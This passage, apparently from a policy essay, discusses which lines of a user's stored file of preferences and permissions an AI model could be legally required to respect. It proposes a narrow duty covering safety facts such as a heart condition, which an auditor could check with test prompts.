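The preference lines are easy to comply with but hard to check, and the reverse is true of the permission lines. A legislator worried about the burden on companies might therefore favor the preference lines. That would be the wrong choice, because making providers load those four lines of text would give Ana little that she can enforce.

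However, the narrow duty leaves out the file's most important line, "I have a heart condition". An assistant that forgets it could harm Ana's health, while one that breaks the spending limit might cost her ten euros.

Lawmakers could add a limited rule for such lines without adopting the broad duty. If Ana marked a fact as a safety matter and chose to share it, the assistant would have to check it before giving advice on medicines or food. An auditor could test this with the same kind of trials, asking for a cold remedy and checking for the warning. The assistant would not be required to follow "Answer briefly", but Ana could change assistants if hers kept ignoring it.
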